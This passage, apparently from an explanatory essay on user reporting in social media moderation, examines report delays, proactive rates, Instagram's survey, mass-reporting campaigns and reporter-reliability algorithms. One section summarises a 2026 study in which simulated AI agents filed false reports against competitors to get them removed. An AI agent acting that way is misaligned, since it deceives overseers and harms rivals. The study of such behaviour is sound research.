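*p* × *S*(*t*) ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p* × *S*(*t*)].

After one day this is 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 11%, and after three days it is 0.025 ÷ 0.825 = 3%. Ordinary training would permanently label the day-old video as unreported. After training, the platform keeps the model that predicts whether a report will come and discards the delay model.

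Real delays may not follow an exponential curve. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) learns the curve's shape from the data. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for the Entire Space Conversion Rate Prediction* (2020) divides the delay into days and predicts the probability of each from the user, the item and the context. That would suit reports, since the delays for a fraudulent shop and a gory video could follow different curves. *Personalized Interpolation* (2025) cites more recent methods, including ones that sample how long to wait before assigning a label (2021), assume a maximum delay (2022) and correct labels that are probably wrong (2023).

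Researchers developed these methods for purchases, and none appears to have published a test of them on user reports. Reports pose an extra difficulty because they stop once a video is removed. If moderators remove a video after six hours, the correction should use *t* = 6 hours, however old the video is now. Otherwise, the lack of reports after removal would count as evidence that people didn't mind the video.

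### Acting sooner, and the mistakes it causes

A *priority queue* puts the most urgent items in front of moderators first. One way to rank items is to multiply the probability of a violation by the number of further views expected. A post with a 90% chance of breaking the rules and 500 further views expected would score 450, while one with a 20% chance and 50,000 expected views would score 10,000. Edelson and colleagues suggest using predictions of future engagement to prioritise review in this way.

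Speed matters most for the few posts that spread widely. In Goldstein and colleagues' first period, 61 viral posts accounted for 45% of all engagement with removed posts, yet their median time online was three hours longer than that of removed posts overall. If reports were ranked by reach, however, moderators would spend much of their time on popular posts that turn out to be permitted. A threat sent to one person would also be reviewed late unless the ranking included severity.

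A platform can instead slow down fast-spreading items until someone has checked them. If it doubles the half-life from six hours to 12, an item removed after 24 hours will have reached 75% of its audience instead of 94%. Goldstein and colleagues recommend studying this approach, but it would also delay many acceptable posts. In their data, only 61 of 9,768 viral posts were removed, so slowing every viral post would delay about 159 others for each one later removed. Many of the delayed posts would be news that people want quickly.

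Platforms can act before anyone complains by predicting violations or reports. X's ranking formula subtracts points for a predicted report, and other systems remove items automatically. According to Trujillo and colleagues, Facebook reported 96% precision and 52% recall for its automated moderation in the second half of 2025. So 4% of the items it flagged were mistakes, and it missed almost half of the violations. If that precision held for all 184 million decisions that Facebook recorded as taken on its own initiative in that period, about 7 million would have been wrong.

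Strict deadlines can increase wrongful removals by encouraging platforms to remove anything doubtful. France's Constitutional Council struck down a law with a 24-hour limit in 2020, partly because the limit left platforms no time to wait for a judge. Fast review can also miss harmful content. TikTok took half an hour to review the notices that digiQ monitored, but left nearly 80% of the content online, including incitement to violence.

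Truong and colleagues recommend removing only obvious cases immediately and showing doubtful items to fewer people until moderators have reviewed them. A platform can restore a wrongly demoted post after review, but by then the post may no longer interest the people who would have seen it.

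## Which moderation failures do user reports miss?

A late report still reaches the platform eventually, but many violating posts never draw one. A valid report is one that correctly identifies a violation, and the rate of valid reports depends on two things:

valid reports per impression = prevalence × reporting propensity.

Suppose violating content makes up 10 of every 10,000 impressions, and 2% of the people who see it report it. After an app redesign, violating content rises to 12 of every 10,000 impressions, but only 1% of the people who see it report it.

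| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating impressions per 10,000 | 10 | 12 | +20% |
| Reporting propensity | 2% | 1% | −50% |
| Valid reports per million impressions | 20 | 12 | −40% |

A team that looked only at reports would take this as good news. Having reviewers check the reports wouldn't help, because all 12 are valid. The team could calculate prevalence by dividing the report rate by the propensity to report, but to learn that propensity it would need to know how many people saw a violating post and didn't report it.

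People report some violations more readily than others, so the average propensity to report can fall even if nobody behaves differently. Suppose 5% of viewers report gore and 0.1% report a hoax. If a new ranking changes the mix in every 10,000 impressions from five gory posts and five hoaxes to three gory posts and nine hoaxes, violating impressions rise by 20% but valid reports fall by 38%.

Platforms use falling reports as evidence of success. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* credits new AI systems with an 80% drop in user reports of accounts impersonating well-known people. Such a large drop probably reflects a real improvement, but impersonation may have fallen by less than 80%. The fakes that the new systems miss may be the most convincing ones, which users are also least likely to recognise and report.

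### What Instagram learned by asking its users

Arturo Béjar led Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015 and returned in 2019 for two years as a consultant to Instagram's wellbeing team. In November 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that the company focused on enforcing its own narrow rules, whether or not this reduced the harm teenagers experienced, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). His main evidence was an internal survey from the summer of 2021.

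Slides by Instagram (2024), which became public as a court exhibit, describe how the survey worked. A random sample of users answered questions about five problems drawn at random from a list of 22. For each problem, they could say that it had happened in the last seven days, earlier, or not at all. Users who had experienced any of these problems then got further questions about one of them, such as where it happened and what they did about it.

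Béjar testified that one in eight users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days. In the same age group, 11% had been bullied. Senator Richard Blumenthal said at the hearing that Facebook acted on only 2% of user reports of harmful content.

The 2% figure could mean that moderators wrongly rejected many reports of real violations, or that most of the reports concerned content the rules allowed. Béjar's criticism applies either way. He wanted Instagram to set its goals by what teenagers said had happened to them, since a teenager who receives a sexual message needs help whether or not the message breaks a rule.

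Blumenthal said at the hearing that more than half of users had had a bad or harmful experience in the past week. The survey did find that 51.6% had experienced at least one problem, but its list of 22 problems included app crashes, too many adverts and too small an audience for one's own posts. However, the survey asked each person about only five problems, so the share would have been higher if it had asked everyone about all 22.

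Blumenthal also accused the company of hiding the problem by saying that bullying and harassment made up only 0.08% of content, when 11% of young teenagers faced bullying every week. Both numbers can be correct. If 0.08% of the posts a teenager sees contain bullying, and the teenager sees 1,000 posts a week, the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0008)^1000 = 55%.

This assumes that bullying is spread evenly across people's feeds, which it surely isn't, but a prevalence that sounds negligible can still mean that many people encounter it. The two numbers also measure different things, because the survey counted people who felt insulted or left out, and the rules may not forbid everything that causes those feelings.

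Meta replied at the time that surveys like this were part of its work to keep young people safe and had led to features such as warnings about hurtful comments. The company didn't dispute the numbers in that reply. Béjar testified that he had asked 20 or 30 people at the company, including Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, whether his data contained any mistakes, and that nobody named one.

### Who doesn't report, and why

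People who enjoy violating content have no reason to report it. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation found that Instagram's recommendations connected paedophiles with each other and guided them to accounts selling sexual content involving children. A recommender can make reports miss even more violating content. Suppose one in 50 people would report a certain hoax if the platform showed it to users at random, but only one in 1,000 would if they already believed it. Once the recommender learns who watches such hoaxes to the end, it shows them mostly to believers. Reports then almost disappear, although just as many people may be watching.

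Closed groups have the same problem, since members usually chose to join and outsiders can't see the posts. In private messages, the recipient may be the only person who can object. In Instagram's survey, 68.6% of the people who had recently received unwanted sexual advances said it had happened in messages or chat.

Victims can't report abuse they never see, such as intimate photos of them shared in a group they don't belong to, or a fake account run in their name. Surveys miss these cases too. Instagram asked people whether they had ever "found out" that an account was pretending to be them, so the answers left out victims who didn't know.

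Children may lack a suitable way to report disturbing messages. Béjar told senators that users could mark an advert as sexually inappropriate, but that a child who received a disturbing message had no similar option. According to Fortune (2023), vulgar sexual messages to children didn't necessarily break Instagram's rules. If a child reported a message that broke no rule, the report would count as invalid, and the statistics would show no moderation failure.

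Some users have learned to expect nothing from reporting. Béjar's daughter joined Instagram at 14 and reported repeated sexual advances and harassment, and he says the company did nothing. If a platform acts on one report in 50, and each report has the same chance, someone who has filed ten reports has an 82% chance (0.98^10) of never having seen a result. Someone with that experience could reasonably stop reporting.

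People often respond to a problem without reporting it. In Instagram's survey, the most common response was to block or mute the account, and the second most common was to close the app. Moderators can't tell from either response which rule someone may have broken, and closing the app doesn't even show that the person objected to anything. The effort required also affects whether people give feedback, as Mozilla's test of a more visible button on YouTube showed.

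Each report also concerns a single item, but some harms appear only across many items. In Instagram's survey, 27.4% of girls aged 13 to 15 said that other people's posts had made them feel worse about themselves in the last week, compared with 14.6% of boys. Perhaps none of those posts would deserve removal on its own. A girl who sees one photo of a very thin model may not mind, but a hundred a day could upset her, and the report menu gives her no way to object to how many she sees.

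Finally, people report less if they struggle to understand the reporting form. Suppose users see equally many violations in two languages, but report 2% of them in the first and only 0.5% in the second, because the platform translated the second language's menus badly. The first language will produce four times as many valid reports, so a platform that assigned moderators by number of reports would give less help to the users with the badly translated form. Outsiders can't check how often this happens, because platforms don't publish how likely viewers are to report a violation in each language.

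### How the reporting menu changes the number

A platform can change its report count by redesigning the form. The *Wall Street Journal* published internal documents in 2021 that described steps Facebook had added to its reporting process. Each extra step gives people another chance to give up. If 10% of people gave up at each click, 81% would get through two clicks and 12% would get through 20.

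Those click counts come from a dispute between the European Commission and Meta. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram lacked the simple way to report illegal content that the Digital Services Act requires (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to Arab News' *EU preliminarily finds Meta, TikTok in breach of transparency obligations*, the Commission objected to unnecessary steps and "deceptive interface designs", and warned that Meta's system for flagging and removing illegal content might therefore be ineffective. *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the number of clicks at 11 to 20. Meta denied breaking the law but kept negotiating.

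The two sides settled on 30 November 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), Meta will make several changes in the EU:

- Users will reach the reporting tools in two clicks.
- The form will fill in some details, such as the name of a logged-in user and the address of the post.
- People will choose from common categories, such as fraud, instead of writing a legal explanation.
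- Meta will remove messages that suggest consulting a lawyer before filing a report.
- Reports of illegal content will be clearly separate from reports that a post breaks Meta's own rules.

The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* gives Meta four months, so the new tools should be in place by the end of March 2027. If reports of illegal content then rise sharply, this will not show that Facebook has become more dangerous, because at the 10% dropout rate above, going from 11 clicks to two would by itself multiply completed reports by 2.6. Separating reports of illegal content from reports of rule-breaking will also move reports between the two categories, so researchers won't be able to compare either count directly with earlier years.

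### Why the "proactive rate" doesn't measure what was missed

Meta regularly publishes a *proactive rate*. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* page defines it as the share of the violating content Meta acted on that it found before anyone reported it. As a formula,

proactive rate = *A* ÷ (*A* + *R*),

where *A* is the number of items Meta acted on before any report, and *R* is the number it acted on after one. Violating content that stays online appears nowhere in the formula.

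Suppose users post 1,000 violating items. Automated systems find 95, reports lead moderators to another five, and 900 stay up. The proactive rate is 95%, although the platform missed 90% of the violations. Now suppose the platform makes its reporting form so tedious that reports lead to only one removal. The proactive rate rises to 99%, and four more violating items stay up.

The Senate Judiciary Committee contrasts Béjar's survey with a Meta report that gives proactive rates of 97% for child endangerment and nearly 66% for bullying and harassment. The 97% is a share of only the content that Meta eventually acted on, but the committee describes it as the share of child-endangerment content that Meta acted on before users reported it, which makes it sound as if only 3% got past the automated systems.

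Scam adverts are a more recent example. Meta removed over 159 million of them in 2025, 92% before anyone reported them, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). But the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December 2026, describes millions of scam adverts that people in the EU saw billions of times. The Commission also found that users lacked adequate tools for reporting them. Meta can still contest these findings. If they are right, the proactive rate may be high partly because scams were difficult to report. The Commission suggests letting users report many suspected scams at once, which would help because some fake accounts post them in large numbers.

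### Meta's 2025 decision to rely more on reports

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would rely more on user reports to find less severe violations, so that it would remove fewer acceptable posts. It would still look for illegal and very serious violations itself. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, not counting action against large spam attacks. Meta also switched off some automated systems while it improved them, and required more certainty before removing a post.

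The risk of waiting for reports depends on how likely each viewer is to report a post. If one viewer in 50 would report it, the first report comes after 50 views on average. If one in 1,000 would, the first report takes 1,000 views on average, and a post seen by 500 people has a 61% chance of never being reported. Waiting for reports therefore works best for violations that shock most viewers and worst for those that appeal to their audience. Meta kept one exception to this approach, and still proactively hides content such as bullying from teenagers.

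In early 2025, Meta took action on less content, and users reported a larger share of that content before Meta found it. Meta can check whether people also saw more violations by using its prevalence estimates, which don't depend on user reports. The biggest changes were in violent and graphic content on Facebook. The figures and explanations below come from five Meta reports, including *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

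| Period | Violent and graphic content, share of views on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| January–March 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| April–June 2025 | Higher, no figure given | The effort to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers |
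| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The measured prevalence roughly tripled in a year and a half. Meta said that its effort to reduce mistakes caused at least part of the rise in the first half of 2025, and that it took extra measures to limit the damage. But this is weak evidence against relying on reports in particular, because Meta raised its removal thresholds at the same time. The later figures are even harder to interpret because reviewers had begun to label the samples differently.

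Most other categories changed little. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, which Meta attributes to a spike in March. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* treats these increases as the main news, while Meta emphasises the overall stability. Both descriptions fit the data, because bullying rose by only 0.01 percentage points, but that means people saw about 15% more of it.

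A stable figure for hate speech would be less reassuring, because Meta loosened its hate speech rules in the same month. Prevalence measures only content that the current rules forbid, so if a platform stops banning an insult, that insult is no longer counted, however many people see it.

Meta also says that it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025 and cut them by more than 75% in the following months. These figures are hard to compare because they seem to refer to the number of mistakes. A platform that removes half as many posts at the same error rate will make half as many mistakes.

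Since late 2025, Meta has instead published its *precision*, the share of removals that were correct. It was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, and around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by mid-2026. The estimate for December 2024 implied a precision of 80% to 90%, so the share of mistakes has probably fallen somewhat, if Meta calculated the figures in the same way. Precision doesn't measure missed violations, so a platform could get close to 100% by removing only the most obvious cases.

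Meta's published figures have no comparison group, so they can't show what would have happened without the change. A better test would have kept the old enforcement in some randomly chosen communities and compared prevalence, mistakes and how likely users were to report violations with the rest. It would have to assign whole communities rather than individual users, because a removal would otherwise affect users in both groups.

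### Random samples, surveys and test accounts

Three other methods can find problems that nobody reported.

| Method | What it measures | Problems it can find | Problems it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a random sample of impressions | Prevalence | Violations that viewers enjoy or ignore | Rare violations, harm that no rule covers, patterns across many posts |
| Surveying users | The share of people with a bad experience | Harm in private messages, harm that no rule covers | Violations that people enjoy or don't notice |
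| Running test accounts | What the platform shows a certain kind of user | Recommendations that few ordinary users get | How many real people are affected |

Reviewing a random sample of impressions is the most direct way to check whether moderation is missing more violations, but it takes many reviews. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 10 to 12 violating impressions per 10,000, a platform would have to review about 430,000 impressions from before the change and 430,000 from after it. A type of violation that occurs once in a million impressions would probably not appear in a sample of that size, even if it were as serious as child abuse.

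Even rare reviewer mistakes can distort a prevalence estimate, because nearly everything in the sample is acceptable. If reviewers wrongly mark one acceptable post in 2,000 as violating, a true prevalence of 0.10% is measured as about 0.15%. Better training can therefore change the estimate even if what people see stays the same. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) gives this explanation for a rise in violent content on Facebook, and Meta has used it for several increases since. A platform could check this by having the newly trained reviewers relabel part of the old sample.

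Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use AI to help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. That should make larger samples cheaper to label. But Meta also uses AI to find violations, and says that language models helped reduce nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08% between late 2025 and mid-2026. If similar models both removed posts and labelled the samples, they could miss the same violating posts in both tasks, and measured prevalence would fall more than true prevalence. Human reviewers would have to check part of the sample, including posts the models labelled acceptable.

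Surveys can cover harm that the rules don't, and they can also show whether changes to a platform reduce it. Instagram put some of its survey questions both to ordinary users and to a holdback group that didn't have its wellbeing teams' recent changes. Ordinary users were significantly less likely to say that they had seen violent or disturbing images that bothered them. The survey's designers wanted to detect a difference of one percentage point, which takes about 15,000 answers per group for a problem that about 10% of people have. Since each person answers questions about only five of the 22 problems, the survey needs around 65,000 people in each group.

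Survey results depend on who answers and what they remember. Only 67.5% of Instagram's respondents finished, and those who dropped out may have had different experiences. People also define words such as "bullying" differently. Instagram reduced this problem by listing specific acts, such as threats and insults, though people can still disagree about what counts as an insult.

Test accounts are most useful when the real audience won't report what it sees. At the hearing, Béjar suggested two tests. One is to report an account that appears to sell sexual content involving children and see whether the company acts. The other is to follow such an account and see what Instagram recommends, which shows whether the recommender promotes content that its intended audience would never report. Neither test can show how often real users see such content. To estimate that, researchers would need the platform's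 records of how many people behave like the test account.

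## Can reports be manipulated, and can a recommender reduce them without reducing harm?

Some people file false reports to silence an opponent, and others report whatever they disagree with. Even when every report is honest, a recommender that the platform penalises for reports can distort the count by showing violating content to people who won't report it.

### Organised reporting

Facebook's rules forbid *mass reporting*, in which people work together to get an account or post wrongly taken down. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes a network in Vietnam that the company removed for this. Its members used mostly real and duplicate accounts to file hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against activists and other critics of the government. A few months earlier, Facebook had removed a separate Vietnamese group, E47, which mobilised its members to report posts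 they disliked (Pearson, *Facebook says it removes accounts which targeted Vietnamese activists*). JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023) describes a network linked to Bolivia's government that combined fake accounts with mass reporting of opposition figures.

The most detailed account concerns a network in Pakistan that Facebook suspended in August 2020. *Reporting for Duty* (Grossman, Ewald and colleagues, 2020) found that the network targeted people it considered critical of Islam, the government or the army, as well as members of the Ahmadi religious minority. Organisers posted direct links to the reporting forms for up to 80 profiles at a time. Some groups told members to report only from fake accounts and to keep at least two. A browser extension called Auto Reporter filed reports automatically and paused for a minute after every ten, presumably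 to avoid suspicion.

It's unclear how well the reporting worked. Grossman and colleagues identified 208 targeted profiles that were no longer online, but they couldn't tell whether the reports were the cause. Many of those profiles had deliberately insulting fake names, which Facebook's rules forbid, so some of the reports were valid even though their purpose was to silence critics. One member had reported a prominent human rights activist, who was still on the platform.

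When someone often submits clearly unfounded notices, EU law requires platforms to issue a warning and then stop processing that person's notices for a time. Very large platforms did this only 438 times in the second half of 2025, according to Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. They imposed 1.65 million suspensions for unfounded appeals, nearly all at YouTube. False reports may be more common than the figure of 438 suggests, since platforms may not detect them or may deal with them in other ways.

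### Disagreement and habit

Many unreliable reports come from people who aren't part of a coordinated campaign. Tessa Lyons, who managed Facebook's work on misinformation, told The Washington Post that people often report a story as false because they disagree with it or want to hurt its publisher (*Facebook is rating the trustworthiness of its users to fight fake news*). *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (2015) describes "false flaggers" who used a harassment form to draw reviewers' attention to their own side of a dispute.

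However, a rejected report isn't necessarily dishonest. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers notices of illegal content in the EU in the first half of 2025. Facebook removed or restricted content in response to only about 19% of the 653,888 notices from users. For *trusted flaggers*, organisations that national regulators have approved, the figure was 79% of 401 notices, although this excludes another 339 about Facebook or Instagram, none of which led to action. The difference may arise because ordinary users know less about the law.

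Some people use a button in a way its designers didn't expect. In July 2015, Facebook engineers Tas and Wang announced in *A Better Understanding of “Hide”* that Facebook was starting to give hides less weight, but only for a small group of people who hid almost every post in their feeds, even posts they had liked or commented on.

Suppose a typical user hides 5% of the posts they don't want and 0.1% of the posts they do want. They are then 50 times as likely to hide an unwanted post as a wanted one, so a hide is strong evidence that they don't want the post. If another user hides 95% of unwanted posts and 90% of wanted ones, the ratio is only 1.06, so their hides provide almost no evidence.

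Tas and Wang expected a change to Facebook's feed to increase the total number of hides, because people who hide most of the posts they see would see more posts. They said the change improved the feed, but a team that judged it by the number of hides would have rejected it.

### Learning whose flags to trust

A platform can estimate how reliable each person's flags are. *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues, 2017) introduces an algorithm called Detective that does this. Each day it selects a few news stories for experts to check, and the platform blocks those that turn out to be fake.

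Detective uses two numbers for each user: the probability that they flag a fake story they see, and the probability that they flag a genuine one. It then applies Bayes' rule. Starting with the odds that any story is fake, it multiplies them, for each person who saw the story, by

probability of this person's reaction if the story is fake ÷ probability of the same reaction if it's genuine.

Suppose 20% of stories are fake, so the starting odds that a story is fake are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Ana flags 90% of fake stories and 10% of genuine ones, while Ben flags 60% and 40%. A flag from Ana multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, and a flag from Ben multiplies them by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. The absence of a flag multiplies the odds by 0.1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.11 for Ana and 0.4 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.67 for Ben.

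| Who flags the story | Odds that it's fake | Probability that it's fake |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.25 × 9 × 1.5 = 3.38 | 77% |
| Only Ana | 0.25 × 9 × 0.67 = 1.5 | 60% |
| Only Ben | 0.25 × 0.11 × 1.5 = 0.04 | 4% |
| Neither | 0.25 × 0.11 × 0.67 = 0.02 | 2% |

A platform that only counted flags would treat the two middle rows alike. Detective multiplies each probability by the number of views that blocking the story would prevent, and sends the highest-scoring stories to the experts.

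Most people ignore most of what they could flag, and the algorithm can allow for this. If Ana considered only one in 100 of the stories she saw, she would flag 0.9% of the fake ones and 0.1% of the genuine ones. Her flag would still multiply the odds that a story is fake by 9, but not flagging it would multiply them by 0.99, which is hardly any evidence.

Detective estimates each user's two numbers from the experts' verdicts. If it starts by treating all values as equally likely, then for someone who has flagged nine out of ten fake stories, it estimates the chance of flagging a fake story as (9 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2) = 83%. The range of plausible values around the estimate is very wide for a newcomer.

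A platform that always relies on its best estimate of each user's accuracy might never find out who its best reporters are. Tschiatschek and colleagues give an example with two users, one known to be slightly better than chance and the other either always right or always wrong. An algorithm that relies on its best estimates can follow the first user forever and never learn which is true of the second.

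Detective therefore draws a random value from the plausible range for each user's reliability and treats it as correct for that day. A newcomer's value will sometimes be high, which makes the stories they flagged more likely to go to the experts. Detective thus uses some reviews to find out whether the newcomer is reliable. As verdicts accumulate, the range narrows and the random values stay close to the user's true reliability.

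Tschiatschek and colleagues tested Detective on a real Facebook friendship network of 4,039 people, but with simulated stories and flags. Each of the 100 rounds added 25 new stories, and experts checked five stories per round. Detective performed nearly as well as an algorithm that was given every user's true accuracy. It also worked when most users were spammers, while an algorithm that treated everyone as equally reliable got worse. Detective could use the spammers' flags because the simulated spammers were wrong 90% of the time, so a flag from one of them was good evidence that a story was genuine.

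Real manipulators can be less predictable. They can flag honestly for months before they attack, or open new accounts with no history. The calculation also assumes that people flag independently. If ten people like Ben flag the same story, and we leave everyone else out of the calculation, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 14.4, a probability of 94%. If nine of them were following the tenth, the correct probability would be 27%.

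Ordinary users may also flag too few items for a platform to learn how accurate they are. In the main simulation, everyone assessed every story they saw, whereas most people who flagged anything on Kuaishou flagged at most one video in 1,000. Tschiatschek and colleagues cite a 2017 LinkedIn study by David Freeman, which found that only a few users had a lasting ability to spot fake accounts.

The Washington Post reported that by 2018 Facebook was giving users a trustworthiness score between zero and one. Tessa Lyons, a Facebook product manager, said that the score was one of thousands of signals and that users had no single overall score.

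### When the reviewers are wrong

Detective treats the experts' verdicts as the truth, so it repeats their mistakes. Suppose someone correctly reports 100 slurs in a dialect that the reviewers barely understand, and the reviewers uphold only 30 of the reports. The platform will conclude that 70% of this person's reports are false, and will ignore reports from someone who could have corrected its reviewers. Mistaken verdicts can also make people who report harmless posts look reliable. Facebook at first removed the *EastEnders* kiss, so a reliability score would have rewarded the people who flagged it.

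According to the European Commission, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users in the EU appealed through the platforms' own systems. The error rate for all decisions is probably lower, since people are more likely to appeal a mistake.

Attackers can exploit reviewers' mistakes. *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes "poison reports", false reports meant to damage a platform's ability to recognise true ones. If reviewers accept enough poison reports, the platform will trust the wrong people.

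Scoring people by whether they agree with the platform can also change what they say. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied Community Notes, where X users write notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. Since September 2022, a user's score has depended on whether their ratings match the final outcome, and new users must reach a minimum score before they can write notes. After the change, the share of raters on the minority side of the main ideological divide fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people who were active before and after, the correlation between how well a note matched their views and how they rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

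Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that people in the minority began to rate strategically. That's plausible, but the study had no randomised comparison group, and Elon Musk took over Twitter in October 2022. The lower correlation could also mean that people had become less partisan, which would be an improvement.

One proposal for X's Community Notes is to give more weight to people whose ratings are consistent, whether or not they agree with the majority. The method predicts each rating from the note's general helpfulness, the rater's usual leniency and how well the note fits the rater's views. It then measures how much the person's ratings vary around these predictions, and weights each person by 1 ÷ variance. Someone with a variance of 0.05 counts four times as much as someone with 0.2. This method predicted unseen ratings better than X's did. But predictable raters can still be wrong,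 and members of an organised group might be very predictable.

### Building up a reputation in order to misuse it

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated AI agents that competed and could report each other for breaking rules. In one of the three settings, the agents marketed products on social media. Half of the agents were badly behaved, some because they had been trained on unrelated harmful material such as bad medical advice. When any report led to the reported agent's removal, even the agents trained on unrelated material filed false reports against their competitors in two of the settings, and well-behaved agents were removed almost as fast as badly behaved ones.

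Ye and Steinhardt then gave each agent a reputation based on how many of its reports a checker had upheld (*v*) and rejected (*f*):

reputation = (2 + *v*) ÷ (3 + *v* + *f*).

A new agent starts with a reputation of two thirds. The system adds up the reputations of everyone who reports an agent, and checks that agent only when the total reaches two thirds. However, an agent can file enough true reports to keep a decent reputation while also filing false ones. To prevent this, the system gives false reports more weight than true ones, and increases the weight with each further false report. With a penalty factor of 3, the first false report adds 3 to the denominator of the agent's reputation instead of 1, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9.

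| Upheld reports | Rejected reports | Reputation with equal weights | Reputation with rising penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 52% | 7% |
| 90 | 10 | 89% | 36% |
| 900 | 100 | 90% | 6% |

The version with rising penalties was the best or second best of five methods in 11 of 12 tests. A harsher rule removed anyone whose report was rejected. It sometimes did better, but it was worse than chance in one test because it also punished honest mistakes.

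A platform shouldn't copy this formula unchanged, because someone who files 1,000 reports and is right 90% of the time ends up with less influence than someone who files 20 and is right half the time (last row of the table). The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, so they could hardly reveal this problem. A platform could let old mistakes expire or, once someone has filed many reports, base the penalty on the share that were false.

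### Fewer reports, same exposure

Even if every report were honest, a recommender could reduce reports without reducing harm, for example by showing a hoax mostly to people who believe it. If a million views of a violating video moved from people who report such videos 1% of the time to people who report them 0.01% of the time, reports would fall from about 10,000 to about 100, while the number of views stayed the same.

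| Audience | Views | Reporting propensity | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who report fairly often | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 |
| People who hardly ever report | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Reports fall by 99% without any drop in exposure. An A/B test with the report rate as its guardrail would show a large improvement. Moderators would also learn about the video much later.

A penalty based on each viewer's predicted chance of reporting an item, like the one in X's formula, encourages the recommender to show the item to people who are unlikely to report it. With X's August weight of −234, a video loses 2.34 points for a viewer with a 1% chance of reporting it, but only 0.02 points for a viewer with a 0.01% chance. This is appropriate for unwanted content, because people who would object don't see it and people who like it do. But if the content violates the platform's rules, the penalty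 hides it from the people most likely to alert the platform.

The penalty doesn't raise the video's score for anyone, so its views won't necessarily move to a new audience. Suppose each group in the table would have watched the video a million times. If the penalty removes it only from the feeds of the group that reports more, reports fall by 99%, from 10,100 to 100, while exposure falls by 50%. This is an improvement, but a much smaller one than the drop in reports suggests. Views are more likely to shift entirely to the other group when an item has to reach a set number of them, as with an advert whose buyer has paid for a million views.

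A recommender penalized for reports has an incentive to reduce violating content only for users who report often, but nobody seems to have documented this on a live platform. A platform could test for it by removing the penalty for a random group of users and having reviewers check samples of what people saw in both groups, separately for frequent and infrequent reporters. If the penalty reduced violating content only for frequent reporters, that would support the argument.

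### Remedies and their costs

A platform can apply the same penalty to an item for every viewer. If half of the platform's users would report the video 1% of the time and the other half 0.01%, the average is 0.505%, and the video loses 1.18 points in everyone's feed. Showing it to a different audience then doesn't reduce the penalty. But the platform has to estimate this average for a representative audience. If it divided reports by views instead, the rate would fall to 0.01% when the video was shown only to people who rarely report.

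A shared penalty makes permitted but unpopular content harder to find, even for people who want it. It also gives organised groups more power. Suppose a harmless post has 100,000 views and ten reports, and then 1,000 people agree to report it. The report rate rises from 0.01% to 1.01%, and a shared penalty based on that rate grows from 0.02 to 2.36 points for every viewer. With personal penalties, the campaign would mainly affect the participants' own feeds, unless the model predicted that similar users would report the post too.

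*CVE-2023-29218*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes how groups of Twitter accounts lowered a target account's reputation score in March and April 2023 by coordinating to unfollow, mute, block and report it. Twitter disputed that this was a vulnerability and said it had deliberately let such signals affect ranking.

Weighting reports by reliability would weaken these attacks, but new accounts would need to start with little influence. A teenager who reports harassment for the first time would then have little influence too.

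Another remedy is to wait until reviewers confirm a violation before applying a shared penalty. False reports then have no effect on the post, however many there are, unless the reviewers make a mistake. But Facebook took a median of 9.2 hours to act on users' notices of illegal content in the EU, and a post whose views have a half-life of 105 minutes would have had 97% of them by then. Facebook also reviewed about five notices for each one that led to action. It reuses its first decision for duplicate notices, which saves work when many people report the same post. The Pakistani network told its members to report an account's profile photo, cover photo and other parts separately, which could have reduced this saving.

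| Penalty | If the item moves to people who rarely report | If 1,000 people file false reports |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | The penalty almost disappears | Mostly the reporters' own feeds change |
| Shared, applied immediately | The penalty stays the same | The item drops in everyone's feed |
| Shared, applied after review | The penalty stays, but fewer reports may delay the review | Reviewers lose time, and the item drops only if they make a mistake |

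A platform could combine personal penalties for unwanted content with shared penalties for confirmed violations. While a fast-spreading item waits for review, the platform could apply a small shared penalty that expires after a few hours. This would limit both the item's spread and the damage from a campaign of false reports.

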